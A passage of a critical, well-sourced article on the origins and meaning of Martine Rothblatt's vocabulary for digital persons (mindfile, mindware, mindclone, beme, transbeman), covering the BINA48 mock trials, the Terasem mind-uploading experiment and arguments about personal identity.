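# Martine Rothblatt's vocabulary for digital persons: mindfile, mindware, mindclone, cyberconsciousness and transbeman

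## Where and when the words first appear

Martine Rothblatt, an American lawyer and technology entrepreneur, has written since the mid-2000s about minds that run on computers and brought a set of words for them into use. A *mindfile* is the stored digital record of one person's character and memories. *Mindware* is the software that would use this record to think and feel, and a *mindclone* is the double of the person that would result. *Cyberconsciousness* is consciousness in software. The set also includes *beme*, the smallest unit of a person's character; *beman*, a being defined by bemes rather than genes; and *transbeman*, which Rothblatt came to prefer to "transhuman".

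Rothblatt began her career in satellites. She co-founded PanAmSat, launched the vehicle-tracking company Geostar and created the broadcaster WorldSpace, according to a Terasem web biography that Abbott copied into *The Terasem Movement, Inc* (2005). She also founded Sirius Satellite Radio in 1990 and left it to look for a cure when her daughter fell ill with a rare disease, according to the publisher's page for *Virtually Human* (2014), her book on digital persons. In 1996 she started a company for that purpose, United Therapeutics, which makes drugs for lung disease. She and her wife Bina founded Terasem, a group of organisations, in 2002, and most of the early texts come from its journals.

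The vocabulary draws on two older ideas, mind uploading and transhumanism. Mind uploading is the proposed transfer or copying of a person's mind into a computer. The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, says the mind could go into either a cloned body and brain or some other "substrate", such as a supercomputer powerful enough to emulate a brain. In most proposals, a machine scans the brain in fine detail and a computer runs what the scan recorded, whereas Rothblatt's starts from photographs, diaries and personality tests. Transhumanism is the movement of people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, including death. The Observer introduced British readers to one early group, the Extropians, in 1995, and listed space travel, immortality and the end of cellulite among their hopes.

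### The mock trials

Rothblatt argued for the rights of computer minds before she had special words for such minds. On 16 September 2003, lawyers staged a mock trial at the International Bar Association's conference in San Francisco. *Health beyond the carbon barrier* records that Rothblatt organised it. The plaintiff was BINA48, a fictional computer whose owner, the Exabit Corporation, wanted to disconnect it and alter its personality. In *Plaintiff's Brief*, Rothblatt (2006) lists the claims as battery, intentional infliction of emotional distress and, in the alternative, cruelty to animals.

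The Law Gazette reported at the time that the session assumed computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2020. Counsel for the machine argued that a computer clever enough to show initiative deserves rights, while counsel for the company argued that a computer can only simulate feelings. The audience served as the jury and voted for an injunction. Joseph McMenamin, who played the judge, overruled them because the computer had no standing to sue, but he forbade the company to disconnect it while an appeal was pending.

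None of the seven words appears in either account of that hearing. The Law Gazette's reporter wrote of "sentient computers", and Rothblatt's summary refers to "an intelligent machine". Neither account is a transcript, so somebody may have used one of the words aloud.

A sequel followed on 10 December 2005, at Terasem's office in Melbourne Beach, Florida. In it, BINA48 had lost its appeals in California and copied itself to a second computer in Florida. Rothblatt, as its counsel, invoked the Thirteenth and Fourteenth Amendments on behalf of "a transhuman person". Rothblatt was still using the movement's ordinary word, "transhuman", which also appeared in the title of the event, the first Colloquium on the Law of Transhuman Persons, and in Rothblatt's lecture there. The lecture was printed in the first issue of a new Terasem periodical, *The Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (Rothblatt,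 Dedon and colleagues, 2006).

In that lecture she set out four definitions of "transhuman", from "superhuman" to Terasem's own "transbiologically receptive and noetically synthetic human", where "noetically synthetic" means that the person uses electronics for thought. She found the spread of meanings a "constructive ambiguity" and was content for the term to go on evolving. She gave no hint that it needed replacing, which suggests that she had not yet thought of an alternative. She wanted to settle terms early because she thought the law for computer persons should be ready before such persons existed. Her model was the colloquium on the law of outer space, which some thirty lawyers and technologists began in 1958 and which, on her account, led to an international treaty nine years later.

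One of the seven words, "cyberconsciousness", was nevertheless in use by then. The mission statement that Abbott copied on 9 July 2005 commits Terasem to extending human life through "geoethical nanotechnology and personal cyberconsciousness". The statement may well be older than the copy, since Terasem had existed for three years. Neither it nor any other Terasem document found from 2002 to 2005 contains "mindfile".

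### The Stanford lecture of 2006

Five of the remaining six words first appeared together. Rothblatt gave a talk entitled "On Genes, Bemes, and Conscious Things" at a conference on human enhancement at Stanford University on 26–28 May 2006, and said near the start that she would "introduce a new word, bemes". In the printed version, Rothblatt (2006) modelled the word on "meme", Richard Dawkins's term for a unit of culture that passes from mind to mind. Unlike a meme, which has a common meaning, a beme is individual. Her examples include a smile, the memory of a first bike ride and a love of lasagna. Recorded bemes together form what she named Beme Neural Architecture (BNA), by analogy with DNA.

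The names for persons followed from the analogy. Rothblatt said that a being with BNA "is called a beman or a transbeman". "Beman" joins *be-*, for being, to the *-man* of "human". To explain why she did not simply use "transhuman", she cited a remark by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil that we do not call ourselves transmonkeys. She still used "transhuman" later in the lecture, when she predicted that humans would become bemans and transhumans would become transbemans, as if both pairs would be needed. Near the end, she imagined the whole group going into the future "as cyberconscious beings".

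Rothblatt introduced "mind file" and "mindware" much less formally, without defining them or presenting them as new. She said that copying one's bemes would create the "mind file for extending one's unique consciousness". The mindware to go with it did not yet exist, she said, but people working on avatars were "rapidly putting together" its parts.

The lecture was in print by 16 November 2006, when a notice titled *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness features IEET uplift paper* was posted under Rothblatt's name. The printed text is an adaptation, and its footnotes cite web pages as they stood on 28 August, so someone was still working on it three months after the May conference. "Beme" can safely be dated to May because it is in the title of the talk. The other four words were probably in the talk too, and they were certainly in print by November. By 10 December, "transbeman" was established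 enough to replace "transhuman" in the name of Terasem's second colloquium, as the heading of Fonseca-Klein's mock-trial brief, *Charlie Fairfax v. BINA48, (MD Ala. 2006)*, confirms.

### Closing up the spelling

"Mind file" became "mindfile" in the summer of 2007. On 20 July, Rothblatt gave a lecture proposing an experiment to find out whether software could regenerate a person's consciousness from stored records, with psychologists as the judges. *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* published the text in the second quarter of 2008 with "Digitally-Stored Mindfiles" in the title, but this shows only how an editor spelled the word in 2008. A Kurzweil Library news item from 30 July 2007, *Freezing or Uploading?*, gives a safer date. It carried a Reason Online report on Rothblatt's talk at TransVision, a transhumanist conference, and contains both "digital mindfiles" and "mindware".

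Differences in hyphens and spacing have little significance. Rothblatt wrote "cyber consciousness" as two words in the printed version of the July lecture, years after Terasem had begun to write it as one. That lecture did, however, define "mindware", which Rothblatt had left undefined at Stanford, as software able to tune itself until it mimics whoever supplied the data (Rothblatt, 2008).

The last of the seven words, "mindclone", first appeared in May 2008, in *Are we Transbemans yet?* in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* (Rothblatt, 2008). Rothblatt asked whether a computer that psychologists had certified as conscious would have been born. If so, she wrote, it would be "the birth of a mind-clone", who would have to learn quickly that it was in cyberspace and was not who it thought it was. She also hyphenated "mind-file" and offered "thoughtware" as an alternative to "mindware",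 so the vocabulary was not quite fixed.

Rothblatt's explanations of where the words came from also changed. At Stanford she had related "beme" to "meme", but she now described it as an adaptation of "morpheme", the linguist's term for the smallest unit of meaning. She also now described "beman" as partly an acronym of "bio-electronic human". Both explanations are compatible with the earlier ones, but they look like reasons she found after coining the words.

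A year later, *What Are Mindclones?*, a post on Rothblatt's blog dated 3 May 2009, spells "mindclone" as one word and defines it using the other two terms. It describes mindclones as "mindfiles being used and updated by mindware" that someone has set to replicate a particular mind. This is the earliest known text to use the three words together as a system. That October, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank that Rothblatt advised, published a piece calling mindclones "the key to techno-immortality".

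*Virtually Human* then presented the system in a trade book from St. Martin's Press, with a foreword by Kurzweil. The blogger at Turing Church quotes a sentence from the book that uses mindware, mindfile and mindclone together, much as the earlier blog post had. On its page for the book, the publisher capitalizes the three words and tells readers that if they use Facebook or Twitter, they are already on the way to a Mindfile. The words built on "beme" do not appear on that page.

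| Word | Earliest text found | Date |
|---|---|---|
| cyberconsciousness | Terasem's mission statement, in Abbott's copy | 9 July 2005 |
| beme | Rothblatt, Stanford lecture | May 2006; in print by November 2006 |
| beman, transbeman | Rothblatt, Stanford lecture | probably May 2006; in print by November 2006 |
| mind file, mindware | Rothblatt, Stanford lecture | probably May 2006; in print by November 2006 |
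| mindfile (one word) | Conference report in The Kurzweil Library | 30 July 2007 |
| mind-clone | Rothblatt, *Are we Transbemans yet?* | May 2008 |
| mindclone (one word) | *What Are Mindclones?* | 3 May 2009 |

### Coined or borrowed

These dates are for uses by Rothblatt and Terasem, and the earliest known use of a word does not prove who coined it. There is good evidence that Rothblatt coined "beme", "beman" and "transbeman". She introduced "beme" as new in 2006 and still described it as new in 2008, when she also called "bemans" a neologism. No earlier use of any of the three has been found.

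The psychologist David Perkins had already used "mindware" in *Outsmarting IQ* (1995) for thinking tools that a person can learn, and the philosopher Andy Clark made it the title of a 2001 textbook on the idea of the mind as the brain's software. Rothblatt's mindware is a program that somebody would have to write, rather than a set of good mental habits or something that a brain already runs. It is unclear whether she knew either book, and she may have arrived at the word independently, since "-ware" is easy to add to a noun. She used it at Stanford without defining it, which suggests that she expected her audience to understand it.

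The source of "mind file" is easier to guess. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil imagined surgeons gradually replacing his brain with artificial parts. He compared this with a quicker procedure that would scan Ray, "reinstantiate Ray's mind file" in a new, nonbiological Ray, and terminate the old one. He used the phrase again in discussing the physicist Roger Penrose's theory that the brain relies on quantum effects, which, if true, would make mind files harder to reinstantiate. In both places, the file holds data scanned from a brain.

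Rothblatt knew Kurzweil's work well. She had shown his charts in her December 2005 lecture. At Stanford she credited him with the joke about transmonkeys a few sentences before she said "mind file", which she credited to nobody. The evidence is circumstantial, but borrowing seems more likely than coincidence. If she did borrow the phrase, she changed its meaning from a copy of what is inside a person's head to a collection of what the person has put outside it.

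A similar phrase appeared before Terasem's "cyberconsciousness", with a different meaning. In December 1998, William Miller's *Gebser Reprogrammed* proposed that television and the internet were producing an "emerging cyber consciousness" in human beings, more dispersed and more immediate than the old kind. Miller opened with a case that fits Terasem's sense much better, a character in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* who has died and survives only as a construct in computer memory, but he used the phrase only for living people and their media. Terasem's is the earliest known use for minds in software, although "cyber" was by then such a common prefix that others could easily have combined the two words before.

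The nearest earlier wording to "mindclone" comes from an online discussion in October 1996, in which the science fiction writer Damien Broderick replied to a James Rogers. Rogers had imagined that someone "uploaded a perfect clone of your brain structure" to a computer, and argued that the result would be a second thread of consciousness that merely thinks it is you. Rothblatt later used "mindclone" to defend the opposite view. No "mind clone" older than her 2008 essay has turned up in science fiction. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, which dates words by their first known use in the genre, has "mindlink" from 1954 and "mindfood" from 1986 but neither "mindfile" nor "mindware". This is weak evidence that the words were new, because "mindware" was in two book-length works by 2001 but fell outside the dictionary's field.

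## Mindfile, mindware and cyberconsciousness: the data, the software and the result

Rothblatt's fullest early definitions date from 2009, when she explained the terms one by one on her blog. A mindfile holds a person's mannerisms, personality, recollections, feelings, beliefs, attitudes and values, so far as digital records reflect them. LifeNaut, one of two Terasem websites that began collecting such files from the public, instead defines a mindfile by its format, as "a database of personal reflections captured in video, image, audio, and documents". Ruben Novoa, a neuroradiologist and vice president of Terasem's religious arm, quotes this definition in Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2025). The two definitions differ more than they seem to, because a video can show a person laughing, but the person's feelings still have to be inferred from it. Rothblatt assigns that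 task to mindware.

### The file and the program

Rothblatt's post *What is Mindware?* (8 April 2009) defines mindware as operating system software that "thinks and feels the way a human mind does" and sets its own parameters to match the thinking and feeling it can discern in a mindfile. Her July 2007 lecture had given two versions of the first condition, one based on mimicry and the other requiring the software to produce consciousness. The 2009 wording resolves this by requiring the software to think and feel, so a program that merely imitated someone, however well, would not count as mindware. Nobody can therefore tell whether a given program is mindware without first deciding whether it feels anything.

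Rothblatt compares mindware and a mindfile to Microsoft Word and a text file. The comparison is right in that one program can open anybody's file, but Word, unlike mindware, does not rearrange itself to resemble the document's author. The comparison also fails when there is no file. Word then shows a blank page, whereas mindware without a mindfile, according to Rothblatt, "thinks and feels as little as a newborn baby". Since a newborn baby feels something, the capacity for experience must lie in the program, and the mindfile only determines whose character the experience takes on.

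Rothblatt had argued something slightly different in her 2007 lecture, where she restated her hypothesis as the claim that consciousness is "immanent within mindfile psychometrics", as if it already lay in the stored test answers and only had to be extracted. Taken literally, this implies that a sufficiently thorough diary could be conscious. The 2009 version is easier to defend, but it depends entirely on software that nobody had written.

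The definition also weakens her earlier answer about ethics. In the printed lecture, Rothblatt (2008) argued that the project harms no "cyber patient" because none yet exists, and proposed to give any future one information, company and a way to express its needs. In the later post, she warns that mindware with haphazard or shallow settings would be a severely dysfunctional cyberconsciousness. Programmers usually find good settings by trying bad ones, so if the definition is right, they would probably make many damaged minds before they made a sound one.

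### From records to a mind

Mindware first searches the mindfile, including its video, for words, phrases and signs of feeling, and scores the person on a small number of personality traits. It uses these scores to pick the best-fitting personality framework, then adds the person's mannerisms, memories and feelings to it, much as a police sketch artist starts from a basic type of face and adds what witnesses remember.

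Rothblatt theorizes that thoughts and emotions are patterns among symbols. Her example is "apple", which a person's mind links to a taste, various images and the places where that person has come across apples. Mindware would copy each link, with a positive or negative value and a probability. A conversation that would have made the original person think of apples would then make the copy think of them too. Where the records have gaps, mindware would interpolate, guess, or borrow general information about people from the same social and cultural background.

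The software tests tentative versions of the mind by holding thousands of mock conversations with them and comparing these with real conversations in the mindfile. It stops when further revision brings no improvement and the copy has reached what Rothblatt calls "Turing-equivalence" with the original. The name comes from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person. Rothblatt's test is harder in that the software must pass for one particular person, but easier in that the procedure in her post does not set aside any part of the mindfile for checking. A program can do well at reproducing conversations it has already learned from and still fail on a subject the person never discussed on record.

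In the last step, mindware with appropriate settings "becomes aware of itself and a cyberconscious entity is created". The post explains how the software would come to resemble someone, but gives no separate mechanism for the awareness. In Rothblatt's view none is needed, because a mind is such a pattern of associations. Readers who doubt that premise will find the account of awareness incomplete.

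Rothblatt's 2007 lecture had included a check at this stage. She expected there to be many kinds of "candidate mindware". If the finished program showed no autonomy, its makers would revise the mindware and start again. If it did show autonomy, they would look after it and prepare it for testing by psychologists.

### Why self-awareness is not enough

Three months after the mindware post, Rothblatt rejected self-awareness as the mark of a conscious being. *What is Cyberconsciousness?* (2009) defines the term as consciousness in a cybernetic medium and mostly discusses what consciousness is. Rothblatt borrows from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who called "consciousness" a suitcase word, one that carries many meanings.

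Her first reason is that self-awareness is too easy to program. A few lines of code can make a robot vehicle list the terrain, its programmers and itself, but hardly anyone would call it conscious. The second is that self-awareness is all or nothing, while brains evolved by degrees and consciousness probably did too. Finally, a thing might represent itself without feeling anything. People overlook this because every self-aware human they know also reasons, feels and cares about others, so they assume without noticing that self-awareness includes those traits.

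She also doesn't accept feeling alone as sufficient for consciousness. She argues that most people would not call a fish on a hook conscious, even though it may be in pain, because they do not believe that it contemplates the pain or commiserates with other fish. She instead proposes "a continuum of maturing abilities, when healthy, to be autonomous and empathetic". Autonomy means the independent capacity to make reasoned decisions, above all moral ones, and to act on them. Empathy means identifying with and understanding other beings' feelings. A small group of three or more experts with certificates in mental health or medical ethics would judge consciousness by consensus.

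The word "maturing" extends the definition to infants, and "when healthy" extends it to people who are asleep or seriously ill. The definition ranks Hitler above a crocodile, since Hitler made moral choices, though terrible ones, and the crocodile makes none. This suggests that Rothblatt was describing something closer to moral personhood than to experience. She acknowledges this when she calls the definition human-centric, meaning that it measures how closely a being thinks and feels like us. That is a sensible test for a lawyer who wants to know which beings should have rights, but it doesn't settle whether the hooked fish is suffering.

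The clause about experts is a bigger problem. *What is Cyberconsciousness?* compares the panel to a jury deciding whether a defendant had criminal intent, and acknowledges that a jury can be wrong. But a jury can be wrong only because the defendant's intent doesn't depend on the verdict. Making the experts' consensus part of what "conscious" means rules out that kind of mistake, so if the experts can be wrong, their consensus is evidence of consciousness and doesn't belong in the definition.

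### The Terasem experiment

Rothblatt had already planned to use such a panel. In her 2007 version, two psychologists would each interview a living person for twenty-five hours over a year, and two psychologists would later do the same with the software. The teams would then compare notes. If they agreed with a probability above 80 percent that the consciousness was the same, it would be counted as the same.

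The twenty-five hours came from what Rothblatt described as the protocol for transgender surgery, which required two psychologists to be satisfied that a patient's wish was persistent. The 80 percent came from the Self-Consciousness Scale, a questionnaire about how much people attend to their inner feelings and to the impression they make. Scores from two sittings correlate at about 0.8. She read this as a probability of about 0.8 that a person would get the same score again, but a correlation is not a probability. The scale is also the wrong instrument for detecting consciousness, since the undergraduates who took it were all conscious, whatever they scored.

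By 2012 the plan had become a paper, *The Terasem Mind Uploading Experiment*, in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*. The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge, who developed Terasem's questionnaires, quotes its summary in Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2023). The summary describes a "multi-decade test" that compares expert judgments of a person's consciousness, based on digitized interactions, with expert judgments of the purported consciousness of software built on the same records, based on interviews. The null hypothesis is that a mindfile and mindware cannot together produce a conscious counterpart of the person. A panel of psychologists would reject this hypothesis if a year of interviews persuaded them otherwise.

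The two sites, CyBeRev and LifeNaut, had about 500 participants each in August 2011. They collected videos, photographs, documents and answers to personality questions. CyBeRev alone offered more than 100,000 of these questions. Both sites used chatbot software in place of mindware, which did not yet exist.

In the 2012 design, unlike the earlier one, psychologists do not interview the living person. They read and watch what the person left, then talk to software made from the same material, so any trait absent from the records is absent from both sides of the comparison. The psychologists also know they are talking to a machine, which could bias their judgment in either direction. One reader of the mindware post imagined receiving wise and apparently loving advice in a confessional, then drawing back the curtain to find a robot. He wrote that he might still value the advice but would never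 believe that the robot loved him. A panel of enthusiasts might err in the opposite direction.

The paper doesn't define the endpoint precisely, and its recommendations include firmer parameters for the final assessment. Without them, the psychologists have no fixed standard for how close a match must be. A comparison group would also help. The panel could interview software built from a different person's mindfile, or a program that nobody believes to be conscious, and see whether its verdict changed.

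Even with those repairs, the experiment could support the hypothesis far more easily than refute it. Under the hypothesis, records can regenerate a mind when "properly processed with mindware", so no number of failures would show that the records were insufficient, because a believer could always blame the processing. The flow chart in the 2007 lecture builds in this response by sending failed mindware back for revision.

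Rothblatt anticipated the complaint that a panel's belief is not a measurement. She replied that courts ask psychiatrists whether a defendant knew right from wrong, and doctors ask them whether a patient is competent to consent. Because nobody can observe another person's mind directly, society accepts an expert's judgment as a proxy. The reply is partly convincing, but in each of her cases the expert is assessing the state of a human being's mind. No court has had to ask whether a defendant has a mind at all, and psychiatric training gives no special skill in answering that question.

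### Counting personalities

A mindfile contains far less than a brain, but Rothblatt argues that modest data should suffice, partly because a few traits can combine in so many ways. The 2012 paper uses the standard formula for the number of ways to choose *m* things from *n*, which is n!/(m!(n−m)!). For 24 traits taken 4 at a time, this gives (24 × 23 × 22 × 21)/(4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 10,626 combinations.

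The 10,626 combinations are too few to tell everyone apart. If the seven billion people alive in 2012 were spread evenly among them, about 660,000 people would share each combination. The formula also treats each trait as either present or absent, with no degrees.

The 2009 post does better by allowing degrees. Rothblatt supposes that mindware scores each person from −100 to +100 on the "Big Five" traits of mainstream personality psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. With 201 possible scores on each trait, there are 201⁵, or 328,080,401,001, possible combinations. She concludes that this is enough to make every personality unique.

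On generous assumptions, nearly everyone would have a unique profile. The world had about 6.8 billion people in 2009, which gives about 48 possible profiles per person. If scores were distributed at random, about 2 percent of people, or roughly 140 million, would share a profile with someone else. Real scores cluster around the average, so the true number would be much higher. A questionnaire also cannot reliably distinguish 201 grades. A test whose scores correlate at 0.8 from one sitting to the next has a typical error of almost half a standard deviation, so the same person would often get a different profile a week later.

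Using more traits would make the profiles unique. Bainbridge, analyzing answers to a hundred Big Five items, found fifteen dimensions when he let the statistics decide the number, and he calls the Big Five "only a starting point" for describing individuals in detail (in Terasem's 2023 issue). With fifteen traits, the number of possible profiles passes 10³⁴. But a profile can distinguish people without describing them well. A nine-digit passport number can distinguish a billion people, yet you can't learn from it how any of them would comfort a friend. Rothblatt likens the profiles to sizes of jeans, where more sizes mean a better fit, but jeans can fit someone perfectly without capturing much about them.

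The five scores supply the framework, and the mindfile supplies the memories and habits that are added to it. Rothblatt does not claim that the scores alone make a mind. The calculation therefore shows only that mindware would have enough settings. Whether a mindfile is sufficient depends on how many memories and habits mindware would need, which is a separate question.

### What the records leave out

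Rothblatt points to human limits to argue that a copy would need to match only what the original person retains. People have half a dozen basic expressions and a dozen or two emotions, she writes, and cannot recall more than a tenth of what they saw or heard the day before. But an experience can change someone who no longer remembers it. Her other remedy is to fill gaps with general cultural information, which makes the copy most like everyone else wherever the person went unrecorded.

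The sites' experience shows that collecting data is hard even when people are willing to give it. In Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2024), Matthew Stevenson and Bainbridge looked back at the old CyBeRev questionnaires, which asked two questions about each statement and recorded both answers with one click on a grid of 64 squares. Many users clicked near the four corners, so a click often recorded one of about four opinions when it could have recorded any of 64. Stevenson and Bainbridge blame fatigue and the lack of a neutral option.

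LifeNaut introduced a new set in September 2024, and that year its developers merged CyBeRev into it. Four modules by Bainbridge now contain 500 items each:

| Module | What the user rates | The two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2100 | Predictions about the future | How likely is it? Would its effect be good or bad? |
| Beliefs | Statements about the present world | Is it true? Does it matter to you? |
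| Experiences | Things that happen to people | Would it be good or bad for you? How recently have you done it? |
| Self | Personal attributes | Is it good or bad? How much of it do you have? |

Each question has a nine-point scale with a neutral middle, and the four modules yield 4,000 ratings. Two Big Five tests add 606 items, and there is a short test of gratitude. Users can also attach comments, keep a journal, and upload files. The questionnaires are free. Stevenson and Bainbridge note that LifeNaut does not ask for proof of identity, which protects privacy but means nothing confirms whose mind a file describes.

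The ratings record a person's opinions well but their manner poorly. Novoa recommends short clips of everyday moods and gestures over holiday footage, and contributions from friends and relatives, who notice things the subject misses. He estimates that twenty minutes a day for five years, about 600 hours in total, makes a strong mindfile. He also sees a dilemma in painful memories, because leaving them out may distort the reconstructed personality, while including them exposes the living person. No test has yet shown that 600 hours, or any other amount, is enough, because the software that would use the file does not exist.

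### Imitation and experience

In *Why Worry About This Sci-Fi Stuff Now?* (2009), another post on her blog, Rothblatt forecast mindclones for about $1,000 by the end of the 2020s. Her example starts with a computer that has 2/100,000 of a human brain's capability. If that capability doubles every year, it passes the brain's in the sixteenth year, 2025. Doubling every two years would postpone this to 2041. However, the calculation covers only processing power, and does not predict when programmers will know how to use it.

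In December 2025 Novoa wrote that "no true MindWare currently exists". He proposes joining a large language model to ACT-R, a program from Carnegie Mellon University that simulates human thought using explicit rules. Stevenson and Bainbridge had tried something simpler. They suggest taking the predictions a user rated most positively, uploading them to ChatGPT-4 as a text file, and questioning the chatbot about them. They think chatbots are "becoming a reasonable means" of emulating the person in a mindfile, but warn users not to trust the results blindly. Their article describes LifeNaut's questionnaires in detail but names no program on the site that turns the answers into a mind.

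Language models have made imitating a person look much more feasible than it did in 2009, but they have done less to show that the imitation would be conscious. At a Terasem colloquium in December 2025, the philosopher David Pearce called current AI systems "digital zombies" that talk about consciousness more eloquently than most people but have none, according to a largely AI-written summary in Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2026). His argument concerns binding, the way a brain's roughly 86 billion neurons give a person one unified field of experience. Pearce knows of no mechanism by which an ordinary digital computer could achieve such unity. He suspects that brains do it through quantum effects, but concedes that this is a conjecture with strong counterarguments and proposes a laboratory test.

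If Pearce is right, even a perfect simulation of a brain would feel nothing, so mind uploading fails along with mindware. But one can doubt mindware without accepting Pearce's view. David Chalmers, whom Rothblatt presents as believing in a "metaphysical spirit", in fact holds that a machine with the same functional organization as a brain would be conscious. Mindware is designed to copy what the person said and did, using whatever internal processes give the best match, rather than to copy the brain's organization. Its makers would keep revising it until it talked like the original, so the resemblance shows that they succeeded in that but is weak evidence of anything else.

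Rothblatt replied in 2009 that nobody can disprove the rival theories or her own, so readers must choose one or stay agnostic. She thought philosophers would keep arguing, while ordinary people would accept software emotions that seemed as real as their neighbors'. She may well be right about ordinary people, but her prediction is about what they will believe. That fits poorly with the experiment, whose hypothesis she had called valid because it was testable.

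Pearce's own test for consciousness would link the machine directly to a mind known to be conscious, rather than judge its behavior. At the same colloquium, Gregory Stock, a writer on technology who is building an avatar of himself with Hanson Robotics, asked whether it matters if a simulation is actually conscious, so long as it believes it is and nobody can tell it from the original. It may not matter to a widow who wants to hear a familiar voice, but it is crucial to someone who fills in 4,000 ratings in the hope of surviving death, because that person would not survive as an unconscious double.

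## Mindclone, beman and transbeman: who the digital person is

In *What Are Mindclones?*, Rothblatt defines a mindclone as "a software version of your mind". It has all of a person's thoughts, recollections, feelings, beliefs, attitudes and values, and it experiences the world from whatever machine it runs on. She claims that the mindclone and the original are the same person. She writes that people whose bodies died would not feel that they had died, though they would miss their bodies more sorely than amputees miss a limb.

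Most of what Rothblatt hopes for from mindclones depends on this second claim, because if the copy is a different person, it may comfort the family but the person who died is still dead.

### The identity argument

Rothblatt made the argument partly in that post and partly in an essay that IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, published in October 2009. It runs roughly as follows:

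1. A person is a pattern of thought and character, not a body.
2. Software can reproduce the pattern.
3. A person's identity goes wherever the pattern goes.
4. So one person can exist in two places at once.

The second premise is a technical forecast, and we can accept it for the sake of argument. Rothblatt supported the first with a good example in a 2010 essay, also published by IEET. If someone cloned a priest from his DNA, the clone would look like the priest but would probably have a different occupation, and a parishioner who loved the priest would have no reason to love the clone. A mindclone that thought and talked like the priest would seem to be the man himself. Most people would agree about the genetic clone, so the example shows that sharing someone's genes is not enough to be that person, but it doesn't show whether sharing his character is enough.

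The argument depends mostly on its third premise, and Rothblatt's 2009 IEET essay includes what she calls a proof of it. Let *a* be a person's identity, *b* the memories and habits of thought that define it, and *c* a mindclone with the same memories and habits. If *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, then *a* = *c*. She calls this the associative law, but it is the transitivity of equality. A more serious problem is that the equals sign changes meaning, from "consists in" in the first equation to "is just like" in the second.

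Philosophers distinguish being exactly alike (qualitative identity) from being one and the same thing (numerical identity). In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit gives the example of two white billiard balls, which may be exactly alike but are still two balls. If he paints one of them red, it no longer looks as it did yesterday, but it is still the same ball. Rothblatt often points out that people change over the years and remain themselves, and the painted ball supports her on this. But she needs the reverse, that two things are one if they are enough alike, and the two white balls are a counterexample.

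A defender could answer that people are more like novels than like billiard balls, since a novel in a thousand copies is still one novel. Rothblatt uses a similar case. Aaron Lansky's team rescued Yiddish literature by collecting over a million volumes and having them digitized because the paper was crumbling. The reprints were not the old books, but she thinks the literature survived in them, and she is surely right. However, unlike a copy of a novel, a person would care about being the copy that is thrown away.

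### The man who is still there

Kurzweil had described the difficulty eight years earlier, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He begins with some sympathy for the pattern view. A body constantly replaces its particles but keeps its pattern, as a stream keeps its shape around rocks while the water rushes through, so a person cannot be a particular set of particles. He then imagines that someone scans his brain while he sleeps, builds a new Ray from the scan, and tells him when he wakes, as good news, that his old brain is no longer needed. He wishes new Ray well, but concludes that "he's not me, because I'm still here".

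New Ray would disagree, because he would remember growing up in Queens, walking into the scanner and waking up in the machine. Nextgov's *Could We All Have Cyber Doppelgängers in the Future?* (2015) quotes Rothblatt's similar prediction about mindclones, that our cyberconscious continuations "will claim they are ourselves" and will have a right to carry on our activity as citizens. But a copy with those memories would make this claim whether or not it was true, so the claim isn't evidence either way.

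Questioners at conferences have told Rothblatt that surely she would not agree to be killed in favor of her mindclone. Consistent with her position, she replied that she likes her body, but that if the mindclone could have one as good, she would be no worse off "save for the trauma of the killing". She accuses the questioners of circular reasoning, because they assume that the mindclone is not the same person in order to conclude that it is not. Her own reasoning has a similar flaw. She writes that anyone who accepts that a mind can be duplicated has already accepted that a single identity can occur twice, but the questioners accept that a mind can be duplicated and deny that the duplicate has the same identity.

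After saying "I'm still here", Kurzweil considers what would happen if surgeons replaced his brain gradually. There would only ever be one Ray, and his friends would agree that he was the same man. Yet the result would be the same as scanning him and destroying the original. He leaves this puzzle unsolved. The gradual case gives Rothblatt some support, because bodies replace their own material all the time and nobody considers this fatal. But it never produces two candidates for the same person at once, as awakening a mindclone during its original's lifetime does.

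Parfit considered nearly the same case, with a replica on Mars and an original on Earth who learns that he has only days to live. He concluded that the replica is not the original, but that this matters much less than people suppose. In his view, what matters is that somebody continues our memories and character, and the replica does. This position would suit Rothblatt rather well, because it offers a dying person most of the comfort she promises without the claim that two minds running side by side are one person. It would not, by itself, justify making the two share one vote and one bank account.

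### Differences between the copy and the original

Rothblatt concedes that no mindclone would be an exact copy. In *How can a mindclone be an exact copy of a person's mind?*, Rothblatt (2011) asks only that a mindclone share the original person's core memories and forget in a similar pattern, because people forget so much anyway. The two should be alike enough for the original person to say that each is the other.

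"Close enough" is a sensible standard for a good copy, but it invalidates the proof because, unlike equality, it doesn't carry along a chain of copies. A mindclone could be close enough to its original, and a second mindclone close enough to the first, yet the tenth could resemble the original only about as much as a cousin does. In her 2009 essay for IEET, Rothblatt uses strict equality to prove that the mindclone is the original, then describes identity as a "fuzzy cloud" that can be present to a greater or lesser extent.

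Her other main reply is that the two minds would synchronize. High-speed links would connect both to a common mindfile, and each would note what the other had done. Such a pair would be closer than Kurzweil and new Ray. But if the original had a toothache, only the original would feel it at the time, and the mindclone would receive a record or memory of it afterwards.

Rothblatt's view does not depend on the link. In *What Are Mindclones?* she allows that some people and their mindclones will stop updating each other and live apart, but she holds that they remain one person. She compares the separation to a blackjack player splitting two eights. The comparison works against her, because the player then has two hands with a bet on each, and one can win while the other loses.

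She also imagines someone who lives for ten years in Ethiopia and then ten in China, visiting a friend after each stay. The friend would notice changes each time but still recognize the same person. This is true, but the traveler lived in the two countries one after the other. The example would match the case of a mindclone only if one mind spent the decade in Ethiopia while the other spent it in China. The friend might recognize both but would still have two visitors.

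Three years later, in *The Legal Status of Multiple Revived Versions of a Person*, Rothblatt (2012) answered the objection differently. She observed that people are often "of two minds" and yet keep "the fiction of a singular, constant identity", and argued that if inner conflict doesn't divide a person, conflict between versions need not either. But a woman who can't decide whether to move house is torn because she is aware of both wishes. Two versions out of contact could disagree without either being torn, if one had decided to move and the other to stay.

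### Same person or new person

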